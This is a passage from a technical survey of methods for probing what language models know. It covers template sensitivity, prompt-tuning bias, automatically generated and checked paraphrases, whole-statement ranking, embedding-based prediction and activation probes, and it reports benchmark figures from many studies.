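Suppose a model has learned 80% of the capitals in a test and 80% of the company founders. The template for capitals elicits 95% of the facts the model has learned, while a clumsier one for founders elicits 60%. The model will score 76% on capitals and 48% on founders, and a reader will conclude that it has learned a much larger share of the capitals, even though the whole difference comes from the templates.

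*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) gives a real but extreme example. The researchers trained a model on statements of the form "The capital of [country] is" and then tested it on the same facts in 16 forms. The model completed "Indeed, the capital of [country] is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but "[Country]'s capital is" only 3.9% of the time. The average over all 16 forms was 50%. Ordinary models are trained on facts in many more forms, so this result doesn't show how large the problem usually is. But both of the prompts quoted here are natural English, and a careful prompt writer could have chosen either.

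By the earlier formula for template effects, if each relation has one template with an independent error of 5 points, the difference between two relations has an error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. Using five templates for each relation lowers this error to about 3.2 points. A designer can also give every relation the same mix of forms, such as two questions and three unfinished sentences, so that the relations don't also differ in form.

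Comparisons between methods have the same weakness. Voronov and colleagues examined two published techniques for choosing worked examples. The developers of each technique had tested it with a single template of their own. On shared random templates, one technique usually beat randomly chosen examples, but its results varied widely with the template. The other did worse than random choice. The setup differed from the original studies in other ways, so this doesn't refute their results, but it is unclear how much of the reported gains came from the templates.

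A researcher comparing models can give them all the same prompts or give each its own best prompt, and the choice can reverse the result. With the same plain instruction, Muse Spark 1.2 solved 31.9% of the chess puzzles and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 26.3%. With the best tuning method for each, Flash Lite led by 33.9% to 32.7%. Tuned scores estimate what a skilled user could get from each model, but they depend on how well the tuning worked.

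Identical prompts aren't neutral either. To keep the comparison controlled, Fouilhé and colleagues limited every model's generated answers to ten tokens, accepting that this prevented reasoning models from reasoning. That is a sensible default for a test of knowledge use, provided that the report describes the conditions and doesn't present the scores as each model's best.

### Choosing prompts by their results

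Tuning also biases a score if the designer judges the prompts on the same facts that the final result uses. In this invented example, five equally good prompts each have a 50% chance of getting any fact right. The researcher tries them on 20 facts, picks the best, and later tests them all on 20 new facts:

| Prompt | First 20 facts | 20 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 55% |
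| C | 65% | 50% |
| D | 40% | 45% |
| E | 55% | 50% |

Prompt C appears to raise accuracy by 14 points over the average of 51%, but the gain disappears on new facts. This is typical, because with 20 facts each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of five independent scores will on average be about 13 points too high. With 1,000 facts the excess would be only about 2 points, so this kind of luck matters most in small tests, where people also most often adjust prompts by hand.

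A larger test doesn't remove the bias if the prompts really do produce different results. A researcher who expects a model to answer from memory may keep rewriting a conflict prompt until the model answers "Warsaw", and one who expects it to follow the text may stop once it answers "London". With Qwen3-14B, either researcher could have found a template that supported their expectation among the five that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, without falsifying anything.

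Uneven effort can have the same effect. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly for both famous and obscure people. The designer assumes that the failures on famous people must be caused by the prompts, rewrites those prompts and recovers a quarter of the missing answers. The score for famous people rises to 70%, which seems to confirm that the model knows more about them than about obscure people.

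*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) measured how far choosing prompts selectively could change a public ranking. It tested six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings, on 11 datasets with about 40 prompts each. When bge-large used its best prompts and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. When one model used its best prompts and the others used their worst, any of the six could come first, even the one that normally came last. This second case is an upper limit, because nobody who submits a model to a public ranking controls the competitors' prompts.

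Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare the practice to p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. They stress that it need not be deliberate, since a developer may just report the prompt that worked best during development. Most of the models' published scores were above the median for the prompts tested, which fits this explanation. But the BGE models' default prompts did unusually badly on some tasks, so a published score can also be too low.

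The remedy is to finalize the prompts before seeing any results, as the researchers did with the 16 requests for capitals. Readers could then see the complete failures alongside the successes. If tuning is necessary, the designer should do it on separate facts and give every model and relation the same number of attempts.

### The case for hand-written templates

These problems are much less serious for someone who writes one careful template per relation and reuses it. Sharma and colleagues call their manual annotation efficient because it covered at most 470 relations, and the estimate of 78 hours supports that claim. YAGO310 is an even stronger example, with 37 templates for 1,089,040 facts, or about 29,000 facts per template. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024) describes a set of about 19,000 questions built from hand-written templates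 for 42 relations. At ten minutes per template, writing one for each of these relations would take seven hours.

People can also read these templates and object to them. Anyone can see that "In what city was Barack Obama born?" is clearer than "Where was Barack Obama born?", a change made throughout the same question set. A person would reject the birthplace template that the automatic search by Jiang and colleagues chose for "work location".

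Careful writing may reduce sensitivity too. In the Persian study, no model's accuracy varied by more than 5.2 points across the five templates. But Oji and colleagues averaged accuracy over 20 relations, so a template that lowered one relation's score by 10 points would lower the average by only half a point. Their result is good evidence that the overall score was stable, but weak evidence about individual relations.

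The defence therefore works best for an overall recall score. It is weaker for comparisons between relations, because a single template per relation leaves too much to the author's choice of wording, and for conflict tests, because even natural-sounding question forms gave opposite results.

### The costs that remain when writing is cheap

If a language model writes the templates with almost no human effort, the 392 hours for five templates per relation fall to the 157 hours needed for checking. But easier writing also makes it tempting to produce more templates. With 100 per relation, there would be 47,000 to check, which at four minutes each would take about 3,100 hours, eight times as long as writing and checking five per relation by hand. Checking a random sample of 400 would take only 27 hours and give a good estimate of how many templates are faulty, but it would leave nearly all the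 faulty ones in the suite.

Running costs also rise with the number of wordings, but sampling can control them. Putting every DBP100k fact into 100 templates would take about 70 million calls per model, which would cost roughly $5,000 to $640,000 at the prices Lesort and colleagues paid. Assigning templates at random, as Mizrahi and colleagues did, would cut that cost to a hundredth.

Making prompts easier to write does not make results more comparable, and may make them less so by encouraging frequent changes, which are hard to track. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 software projects and found that developers had mentioned only 21.9% of them in commit messages. In a probe suite, an unrecorded edit could look like a change in the model. Even with good records, anyone who replaces the templates has to rerun the old models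 before comparing them with new ones, which is impossible once a company has withdrawn an old model.

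## Producing many wordings automatically and checking them

Researchers have generated probing prompts automatically since at least 2019. The early methods searched for wordings that produced more correct answers. Most current methods use a language model to write paraphrases, then check that each one keeps the meaning of the original question. Improving accuracy can conflict with preserving meaning, because a prompt may score well even if it doesn't express the intended question.

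### Mining and translating templates

Jiang and colleagues built LPAQA, a collection of prompts for LAMA's relations, from Wikipedia sentences and by back-translation. A program searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact and kept the words between them, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "[X] was born in [Y]". When the key word came before both names, as in "The capital of France is Paris", the program used grammatical analysis to extract "capital of [X] is [Y]". For back-translation, a translation program turned a template into seven German versions and each of those into seven English ones, then ranked the 49 results by the probability of the round trip.

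To find out which templates worked, the researchers needed facts with known answers. They collected about 950 per relation, none of them in the LAMA test. They either picked the template with the highest accuracy on these facts or combined several:

score(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ log P(y | x, tᵢ)

Here x is the subject, y is a possible object and tᵢ is a template. The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and the program chose them to make the correct training answers as probable as possible. These are the best LAMA scores for each approach:

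| Approach | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| One hand-written template | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single template | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Weighted combination | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| Right with at least one template | 52.6% | 56.1% |

Some of the gains came from prompts that changed the question. For religion, "[X] who converted to [Y]" beat the hand-written template by 60 points, although many people are born into their religion. Some also came from doing better on common answers. The best combination of prompts raised BERT-base's accuracy by 8.5 points under the usual scoring, but by only 3.8 points when every object of a relation counted equally, regardless of how often it was the answer.

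*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* later checked 200 sampled LPAQA templates by hand. Only 57% were natural English, and about 41% expressed the intended relation for at least some subject-object pairs. One template for "work location" was "[X] arrived in [Y]".

### Searching by gradient

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, dropped the requirement that a prompt should be readable. Their prompts consist of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and a gap for the object. Every fact of a relation shares the same trigger tokens, which a program finds as follows:

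1. Put a blank in every trigger position.
2. Take a batch of known facts and compute the gradient g of the correct answers' log probability at one trigger position. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and the gradient shows which way to move that vector to make the correct answers more likely.
3. Score every token in the vocabulary by v · g, where v is the token's vector, and shortlist the tokens with the highest scores.
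4. Try the shortlisted tokens on another batch of facts and keep the best one.
5. Repeat for the other positions, then choose the version that does best on facts kept aside for this purpose.

BERT-base scored 43.3% on LAMA with AutoPrompt's prompts, about 4 points more than with LPAQA's combinations, although AutoPrompt uses only one prompt per relation. For the position an athlete plays, the search produced "[X] ediatric striker ice baseman defensive [Y]", which is not English but contains sports words. The search can also miss a simple sentence that works better, such as "[X] is the capital of [Y]", which scored 73.9%, against 40.2% for AutoPrompt's version.

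Shin and colleagues also ran an early form of knowledge-conflict test. They put a sentence stating the fact before the prompt, then replaced the object in that sentence with a false one. BERT gave the false object 28.0% of the time with LAMA's templates and 56.4% with AutoPrompt's. But the researchers had searched for new prompts using the falsified sentences, so the search favoured prompts that made BERT copy from the context. The result shows how far tuning the prompt can push a model towards the context, but it is weak evidence of which source the model would otherwise use.

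Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, went a step further with a method called OptiPrompt. A prompt reaches BERT as a series of vectors, and nothing requires those vectors to correspond to real words. Zhong and colleagues therefore adjusted the vectors directly, leaving BERT's weights unchanged, to minimise the loss on N training facts:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log P(correct object | subject, prompt vectors)

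Training used 800 facts per relation, and choosing the best version used 200. Starting from the vectors of LAMA's hand-written templates worked best and raised BERT-base's score to 48.6%. The resulting prompts are vectors that can't be read as text, and the method needs access to the model's internals, so it can't tune prompts for a commercial model that returns only text.

### Answers learned from the training facts

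The 48.6% score may overstate what BERT-base knows, because a tuned prompt may have learned some of the answers from its training facts. Zhong and colleagues raised this central objection about their own method as well as earlier ones. Although the training and test facts don't overlap, and knowing where Dante was born shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born, a prompt can score well merely by making common answers likelier. Cao and colleagues found that the five most common answers to each LAMA relation cover 48% of its facts on average.

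Zhong and colleagues tested the objection with several controls. They first tried to predict the LAMA answers from the training facts alone, without a language model. Always giving the most common object in the training facts scored 17.3%. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name scored 24.6% overall. It scored 62.0% for manufacturers, where it learned, for example, that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

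They then tuned prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights, which holds no facts, so any correct answers beyond chance must come from the tuning. OptiPrompt still produced some correct answers, mostly by making the model repeat the most common object. AutoPrompt produced none. When only the model's word vectors were random, both methods got some facts right.

AutoPrompt failed on the fully random model, but its prompts can still bias the real BERT toward common training answers. For six relations, they produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The prompt for "position held" was "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated", and BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by banning proper nouns and training answers from the prompts, but related words such as "consecrated" had the same effect.

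Finally, Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into "easy" facts, which at least one of three models fitted only to the training facts could predict, and "hard" facts, which none of them could:

| Prompts | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA, best single template | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

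AutoPrompt's lead over the hand-written templates is 26.7 points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its advantage probably came from learning the answers. OptiPrompt's 8.7-point lead on the hard facts is better evidence that tuning can draw out stored knowledge, though a prompt might still exploit patterns that the three simple models missed. BERT may also have stored many of the easy facts, so it would be too strict to dismiss all of the gains on them.

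*Unnatural language processing* (2023) reports that the prompt "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]" worked better on OPT-1.3B than "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]" for finding the continent of a place. This result is especially suspicious because Antarctica was the answer for 72% of the continent facts in the data that Zhong and colleagues examined. If the OPT test used a similar mix, a prompt that simply suggested Antarctica would have done very well.

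Making tuned prompts readable helps people spot such problems but doesn't prevent them. In *ReadPrompt*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) searched for meaningful sentences to use as prompts and got the best results on the benchmark at the time. They could see that the sentences often didn't match the knowledge they were supposed to test. They found the same mismatch in other tuned prompts and concluded that these methods overestimate what models know. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of factual probing, leaves open whether researchers should optimise prompts at all. Those who do should repeat the tuning on a randomised model and report both scores.

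### Comparison with simple manual prompts

Outside factual recall, automatically produced prompts may not score higher than hand-written ones. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Prompting*, compared hand-written prompts with AutoPrompt and a learned-vector method on six text classification datasets, using 8, 16, 100 or 1,000 training examples per class. The hand-written prompts did best in 13 of the 24 combinations of dataset and training size, and second best in eight. AutoPrompt beat them in only three. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, AutoPrompt scored 42.3% with 100 examples per class, while the hand-written prompt scored 74.1%.

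Zhou and colleagues tried four to six manual prompts on each dataset and kept the best, which gave the manual prompts some advantage. All the methods also trained the model itself on the examples, which a knowledge test wouldn't do. The comparison therefore can't show which prompts draw out more facts, but it does show that a few simple manual prompts are a serious baseline and that automatic search sometimes fails badly.

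### Why tuning each relation doesn't scale

With LPAQA, AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, researchers collect training facts instead of writing templates. Collecting 1,000 facts for each of DBP100k's 470 relations would require 470,000 facts, about two thirds of the whole database, and many relations would have too few. Even for "capital of", Shin and colleagues found only 310 training facts.

Tuning prompts for each model multiplies the work again. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) found in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* that AutoPrompt's prompts lost accuracy on models other than the one used to find them. Tuning separately for the 31 models in the template comparison by Fouilhé and colleagues would take 14,570 searches. Rakotonirina and colleagues got prompts that transferred better by using a mixture of models during the search. That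 could reduce the work to one search per relation, but each new relation would still need its own training facts.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, tried to avoid tuning altogether. The idea comes from image recognition, where a program classifies flipped or cropped copies of a picture and combines the results. Kamoda and colleagues wrote one question template for each of 25 relations, and a program turned every question into 30 prompts. It replaced words with synonyms, translated the question into five languages and back, and deleted common words such as "is". The model answered all 30 prompts, and the program added up the probabilities of identical answers:

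score(y) = Σᵢ P(y | promptᵢ)

The procedure chose the answer with the highest total. It needs no training facts and works on a new relation once someone writes a question for it.

Accuracy rose for only three of the seven models, mainly because many of the prompts were bad. The model correctly answered Heidelberg when asked where the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer is buried. The synonym program produced "Accordingly is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?", and translation through Japanese turned the question into one about "the goodly places". The 30 prompts gave 18 different answers, with seven prompts giving "Erlangen, Germany" and four giving Heidelberg. A fourth model improved when Kamoda and colleagues used paraphrases written by GPT-3 and left out one relation that was hard to paraphrase.

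The one consistent advantage of combining the answers was that high confidence more often meant a correct answer. In a test of knowledge, though, combining them hides changes in the answer between wordings, which the extra wordings could reveal. A designer who uses this method should save all 30 answers as well as the winning one.

### Paraphrases written by a language model

The GPT-3 result points to current practice, in which a language model writes the paraphrases and other checks remove the bad ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* describes a typical procedure in detail:

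1. **Generation.** GPT-4.1 mini rewrites each question without changing its meaning. The instruction includes either one of eight structural tips, such as reordering clauses or switching between active and passive, or one of seven tones, such as formal or casual.
2. **Word overlap.** A program divides the number of words shared with the original by the length of the shorter text and keeps only paraphrases below 0.8. This removes near copies.
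3. **Model judge.** GPT-4.1 mini decides, yes or no, whether the two questions have the same meaning and assumptions, with no constraints added or removed.
4. **Entailment.** A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, compares the questions in both directions. Both scores must reach 0.75.

Checking both directions matters because a paraphrase can lose information. "She died in the city of Paris" implies "She died in Paris, France", but "She died in France" doesn't imply either. A check of only whether the paraphrase follows from the original would accept the vaguer sentence.

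Here is the procedure applied by hand to the template "In which city did [X] die?", counting [X] as one word. A careful reader's judgment stands in for the two meaning checks:

| Candidate | Word overlap | Same meaning? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the city where [X] died. | 2/6 = 0.33 | Yes | Accepted |
| In which city did [X] pass away? | 5/6 = 0.83 | Yes | Rejected as too similar |
| Where did [X] die? | 3/4 = 0.75 | No, a country or a hospital would also fit | Rejected |
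| Where did [X] spend the last years of life? | 2/6 = 0.33 | No, people can die away from home | Rejected |

The overlap should be measured on the template, before the name is filled in. Filling in "Franklin Delano Roosevelt" raises the overlap for "Where did [X] die?" from 0.75 to 0.83, only because the name is long.

The second candidate shows a drawback of the overlap rule, which rejects it even though it is a good paraphrase. Small edits like this can matter. Jiang and colleagues found that changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the template for sports positions raised BERT's accuracy by 23.2 points. A designer who wants to measure this sensitivity should keep the near copies, perhaps as a separate set.

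Some versions of the procedure focus more on keeping the answer the same. *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes a system that rejects any change to a number, unit or logical condition that would alter the answer. It checks every variation before any model is tested on it, which stops researchers from discarding paraphrases because they dislike the results. Generators rarely refuse to write a paraphrase. In the study by Lunardi and colleagues, GPT-4o mini refused 31 of 53,966 questions, usually because they contained explicit language.

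### How reliable the checks are

To validate the checks in *Same Question, Different Answers*, five people judged about 1,250 pairs of questions. They agreed with the automatic procedure on 98.0% of the pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K.

As with grading mistakes, small error rates add up across paraphrases. Suppose the disagreements are all faulty paraphrases that passed the checks, and that they occur independently. A SimpleQA question with eight paraphrases would then have a 22% chance of including at least one faulty one (1 − 0.969⁸), and a GSM8K question would have a 47% chance, though a faulty paraphrase won't always change the answer.

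The researchers also repeated the GSM8K test with a second judge, keeping only paraphrases that both judges accepted. Agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. The average number of paraphrases per question fell from 8.44 to 7.30 with GPT-5 as the second judge, and to 4.37 with GPT-5.4 mini.

They concluded that their findings didn't depend on how strict the checks were. That holds for the weaker models. With GPT-5 as a second judge, LLaMA-3 8B's mismatch rate fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. But GPT-4.1's fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. These drops amount to about a dozen questions each, so they could partly be chance. They still suggest that faulty paraphrases may cause a sizeable share of the apparent instability in strong models, which make few mistakes of their own.

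### From five templates to a hundred

*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* applied the same idea to templates. Its benchmark, BELIEF, uses the MyriadLAMA dataset, which covers LAMA's 41 relations. The lead researcher prepared five templates for each relation by hand, including one in question-and-answer form. GPT-4 then paraphrased each template 19 times, which made 100 templates per relation and 4,100 in total. People reviewed the results and removed poor templates.

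GPT-4 sometimes wrote paraphrases that called for the wrong kind of entity. Given "[X] used to work in [Y]", it treated [Y] as a company, so the researchers added a note that [Y] must be a geographic location. The corrected output included "[X] was formerly employed in [Y]", which fits a location, but also "[X] once worked at [Y]", which still suggests a company.

The lead researcher also graded a mixed sample of templates from four datasets without seeing which dataset each came from. A template could be too narrow, like "[X] plays [Y] music" for a relation that also covers the genres of films and books, or too broad, like "[X] died in [Y]", which allows a year as well as a place:

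| Templates | Natural English | Not too narrow | Not too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (hand-written) | 100% | 97.6% | 73.2% |
| ParaRel (hand-written) | 99% | 90.5% | 79.0% |
| LPAQA (mined and translated) | 57% | 34.5% | 22.0% |
| MyriadLAMA (mostly GPT-4) | 100% | 83.0% | 77.0% |

GPT-4's templates were far better than LPAQA's and nearly as good as the hand-written ones. The grader had written the original MyriadLAMA templates and may have recognised their paraphrases, so an independent check would be more convincing.

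BELIEF and *Same Question, Different Answers* use different standards for paraphrases. MyriadLAMA deliberately includes templates that only suggest the relation, such as "[X] spent the last years of life in [Y]", because varied templates may draw out more of what a model knows. The stricter procedure in *Same Question, Different Answers* should reject that template. Loose templates are useful for estimating how many facts at least one prompt can draw out, but they are unsuitable for counting flips.

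### One model in several roles

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, judged whether they were equivalent, helped grade the answers and was one of the 13 models tested. If it tends to overlook a particular change of meaning, it may both introduce the change and approve it. The test may also favor GPT-4.1 mini because, as the judge, it is likely to reject paraphrases it misreads, and those are the ones it would be most likely to answer wrongly. It had the lowest mismatch rate on GSM8K, but it also had the highest accuracy there, which could explain the result without any bias.

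None of these studies measured shared bias in checking paraphrases, but research on model judges gives reason for concern. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge favored its own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also tended to give higher scores to other models from their own family, whereas Llama and Mistral judges did not. This evidence is indirect because both studies measured preferences between answers, not whether judges miss changes in meaning.

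Both of the second judges in *Same Question, Different Answers* were GPT models, so the stricter test can't rule out a bias common to the family. This suggests using a checker from a different developer. Facebook's entailment model and the human annotators provide more independent checks. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used Claude 3 Opus to write the paraphrases, Gemini 1.5 Pro to check their syntax, and people to judge whether they described the same task.

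### A narrow range of styles

Even perfectly checked paraphrases may not resemble what people type. The eight tips and seven tones in *Same Question, Different Answers* all produce fluent sentences. They don't cover typing errors, strings of search terms, regional dialects or learners' English.

Language models also seem to vary their style less than people do. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by models on the same topics. The average distance in meaning between two essays was almost identical, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models, but the average distance in style was 0.348 for people and only 0.089 for models. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found a similar lack of variety in other kinds of writing. For example, about 49% of mathematics problems written by people asked the student to compute something, compared with 81% of those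 written by models. Neither study looked at paraphrases of short questions, which leave less room for style.

*Same Question, Different Answers* describes its results as a conservative lower bound on instability in real use, since real users vary their wording more. That is plausible for variation in style, but faulty paraphrases inflate the measured instability by causing flips that aren't the model's fault. *Say It Another Way* (2025) tries to widen the range of wordings by basing its paraphrases on examples of how real users write, and keeps only those that pass three checks. For a probe suite, a designer could collect a few dozen questions from different people and use them as examples for the generator.

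### Paraphrasing conflict prompts

Tone cues don't suit knowledge-conflict tests. For example, the "confident" tone in *Same Question, Different Answers* could turn "The capital of Poland is London" into "The capital of Poland is certainly London".

It is safer to paraphrase the false statement and the question separately, using only the structural tips. The generator should also work on the template "The capital of [X] is [Y]" instead of the filled sentence, so that it can't correct London to Warsaw or add words that express doubt. The program can fill in the names afterwards, and a person should then read a sample of the complete prompts.

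## Ways of testing that depend less on the question's wording

Testing a model with a set of paraphrased questions, even a carefully checked one, still depends on how the questions are worded. Researchers have tried to reduce this dependence by ranking whole statements, taking sentences from existing text, predicting a model's answers with a separate program, and reading the model's internal states. Wording still affects each of these methods, but at different points.

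### Ranking whole statements

Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, replaced questions with complete sentences. For each fact, a program fills a template with the right answer and several wrong ones, each in turn, and the option whose sentence has the highest log-likelihood counts as the model's answer. In their example, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2, compared with −7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 for Thimphu and −9.8 for Buenos Aires, so the model's answer is Kampala.

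The method gives the model no instructions that it could misinterpret and requires no grading of generated text. It also handles names of any length and works for both BERT-style and GPT-style models, which LAMA's single-token gaps did not allow.

BEAR has 7,731 facts in 60 relations, with three templates for each relation. The answers within each relation are about equally common, so favouring the most common one doesn't raise a model's score. Random guessing scores 4.7%, BERT-large 19.9% and Llama-2-13B 66.9%. A full run requires more than half a million statements, because each fact has about 20 or more candidate answers in each template.

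Overall scores varied by only 0.2 to 1.3 points across templates, but averaging over 60 relations can hide larger differences within each one. If template effects are independent across relations, a 1-point variation in the average corresponds to nearly 8 points within a typical relation (1 × √60). For capitals, BERT-base's accuracy fell by about 80% when the template changed from "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" to "Uganda has its governmental seat in Kampala". Too few countries have their government outside the capital to explain that drop. Llama 2 showed no such drop.

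The position of the answer matters too. If a GPT-style model scores "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the total is:

log P(Kampala) + log P(is the capital of Uganda | Kampala)

The first term has nothing to do with Uganda and favours names that often begin a sentence. Putting the answer at the end removes this problem, because the preceding text is then the same for every candidate. The wording of the candidates still matters, as Janeiro and colleagues showed with "parasitism" and "parasite-host".

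### Confidence over five templates

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, extended BEAR to five templates per relation and tested whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. They converted the log-likelihoods ℓ of the candidate statements into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in answer i = e^ℓᵢ / Σⱼ e^ℓⱼ

Suppose a model picks Kampala in four templates, with confidences of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and Thimphu in the fifth, with a confidence of 0.3. Simple agreement gives Kampala 4/5, or 0.8. Averaging the confidences counts the fifth template as zero for Kampala, which gives 2.2/5, or 0.44.

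One might expect agreement to be a good sign of knowledge, but averaged confidence was much more reliable. This table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25:

| Model | Confidence in one template | Agreement over five | Averaged confidence over five |
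|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.241 | 0.273 | 0.130 |
| BERT-base | 0.367 | 0.338 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.130 | 0.110 | 0.076 |

Agreement can mislead because a model may choose the same wrong answer in every template.

The advantage over a single template is harder to interpret. When templates disagreed, the researchers took the final answer from the template with the lowest confidence. In the example, that would be Thimphu, with an averaged confidence of 0.06. Picking doubtful answers and giving them low confidence makes it easier to get a good Brier score. Comparing agreement with averaged confidence is fairer, since the researchers applied both measures to the same final answers.

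A single template can sometimes do as well as several. For Llama-3.1-8B, Kissling and colleagues also used the margin between the two highest confidences. This margin differed from accuracy by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.8 for confidence averaged over five templates.

### Sentences from existing text

A designer can avoid writing templates by taking sentences from existing text and hiding the answer. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* tested 16 BERT-style models with both kinds of prompt. For one person's year of birth, the template gave "Dennis B. Sullivan (born ___)", while the natural sentence was "Sullivan was born in Chippewa Falls Wisconsin in ___".

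On LAMA's Wikidata facts, BERT-large scored 72% with natural sentences and 30% with templates. This gap of 42 percentage points was the largest in the study. The averages over all models were 21% and 11%. BERT-large came first with both, but some other models changed rank. RoBERTa-large, for example, came seventh with natural sentences and 12th with templates.

The researchers conclude that natural sentences measure a model's knowledge better because they give a higher lower bound on it. But a natural sentence can contain clues that a template leaves out. In one of their medical examples, the model must name the gene that encodes "the amyloid precursor protein". The answer is APP, the protein's initials, so the sentence almost gives it away. BERT had also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the Wikidata sentences, and may have completed some of them from memory without being able to recall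 the same fact in a different sentence.

The medical test used abstracts submitted after December 2021, when the newest medical model in the study came out. A program picked sentences that mentioned exactly one gene or chemical from a list, dropped those containing words such as "we" or "investigate", and hid the name. This produced 88,666 prompts in about a day. Using new text prevents the models from answering by remembering the sentence, but an abstract may report a discovery that they could not have learned.

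This method suits large probe suites in fields with plenty of text, where differences in wording partly average out. The largest model tested had 355 million parameters, so the size of the gap may differ in current models. GPT-style models would also need sentences that end with the answer, or BEAR's method of scoring whole statements.

### Predicting answers from embeddings

Sharma and colleagues developed PEEK, a method for estimating which facts a model knows without asking about each one:

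1. Turn a small sample of facts into statements, using one hand-written template per relation.
2. Ask the model whether each statement is true, or whether it is false, choosing between the two questions at random. Record whether its yes-or-no answer is right.
3. Use an embedding model to turn each statement into a list of numbers.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict the recorded results from those numbers, then apply it to the rest of the database.

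On DBP100k, the best embeddings correctly predicted 91.1% of the results for GPT-4o mini and 88.7% for GPT-4o. Always predicting the more common result would have scored 66.7% and 69.5%. On YAGO310, the best accuracy for GPT-4o was only 60.3%, against a baseline of 51.2%. Text embeddings usually did better than a graph model, which represents a fact by its place in a network of entities and relations. Each test set was a small part of a sample of about 700 to 1,100 facts, so differences of a few points mean little.

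PEEK's predictions for Llama-3.3-70B were no better than chance. That model had answered about 51% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. All the statements were true, but the program randomly chose which question to ask about each one, so a model that always said "yes" would also be right about half the time, depending on the question chosen. No embedding of the statement could predict that choice. The failure may therefore come from the prompt rather than from anything unusual about the model's knowledge.

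Another reason to doubt the labels is that GPT-4o answered 66% of the questions correctly in a 0.1% sample of DBP100k, but only 40% in a 1% sample. Chance variation in the smaller sample should be about 2 points, so some other difference must have affected the results. A designer could get more reliable labels by asking about each sampled fact in several wordings and training the classifier to predict the share of correct answers.

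Sharma and colleagues' approach avoids more than 99% of the calls to the tested model, though they don't report a measured saving. At the prices Lesort and colleagues paid, calls for the remaining 697,000 DBP100k facts would cost about $50 with GPT-4o mini and $6,400 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two best embedding models each contain a language model with about 7 billion parameters, which has to process every statement. PEEK would therefore save little when the tested model is equally small.

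Even 91% accuracy would leave about 62,000 wrong predictions in DBP100k. The method is best for finding areas where a model probably has gaps, which the researcher can then test directly.

### Reading internal activations

Tighidet and colleagues used a model's activations (its internal states) to predict whether it would give a memorised answer or the one given in the prompt. A typical prompt was "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan. Elvis Presley is a citizen of". They labelled each prompt by the model's answer and discarded those that produced neither answer.

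The researchers sorted the relations into eight groups, such as geography and religion. They trained a linear classifier on seven groups, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this for every group. Each test set had equal numbers of memorised and in-context answers, so guessing would score 50%. The highest accuracy was 87%, for Pythia-1.4B, using activations from its 15th layer at the end of the relation in the unfinished sentence. As a control, they used activations from the first token of the prompt, which comes before the false claim, and accuracy was about 50%.

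To balance the classes, the researchers used only a random selection of the in-context answers. In some cases, accuracy varied across selections with a standard deviation of up to 11 points. Group sizes ranged from six examples to 2,815. Because the relation usually ends just before the answer, the classifier may partly detect which word the model is about to write. However, classifiers also beat chance at the false object, before the second sentence begins.

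This method still relied on a hand-written description and example for each relation. The conflict prompts all had the same layout, a false statement followed by the same statement left unfinished, so holding out relation groups tested the classifier on new relations but not on new layouts. It would be useful to train the classifier on this layout and test it on the question-and-answer and "Of course" templates, which gave opposite results for Qwen3-14B.

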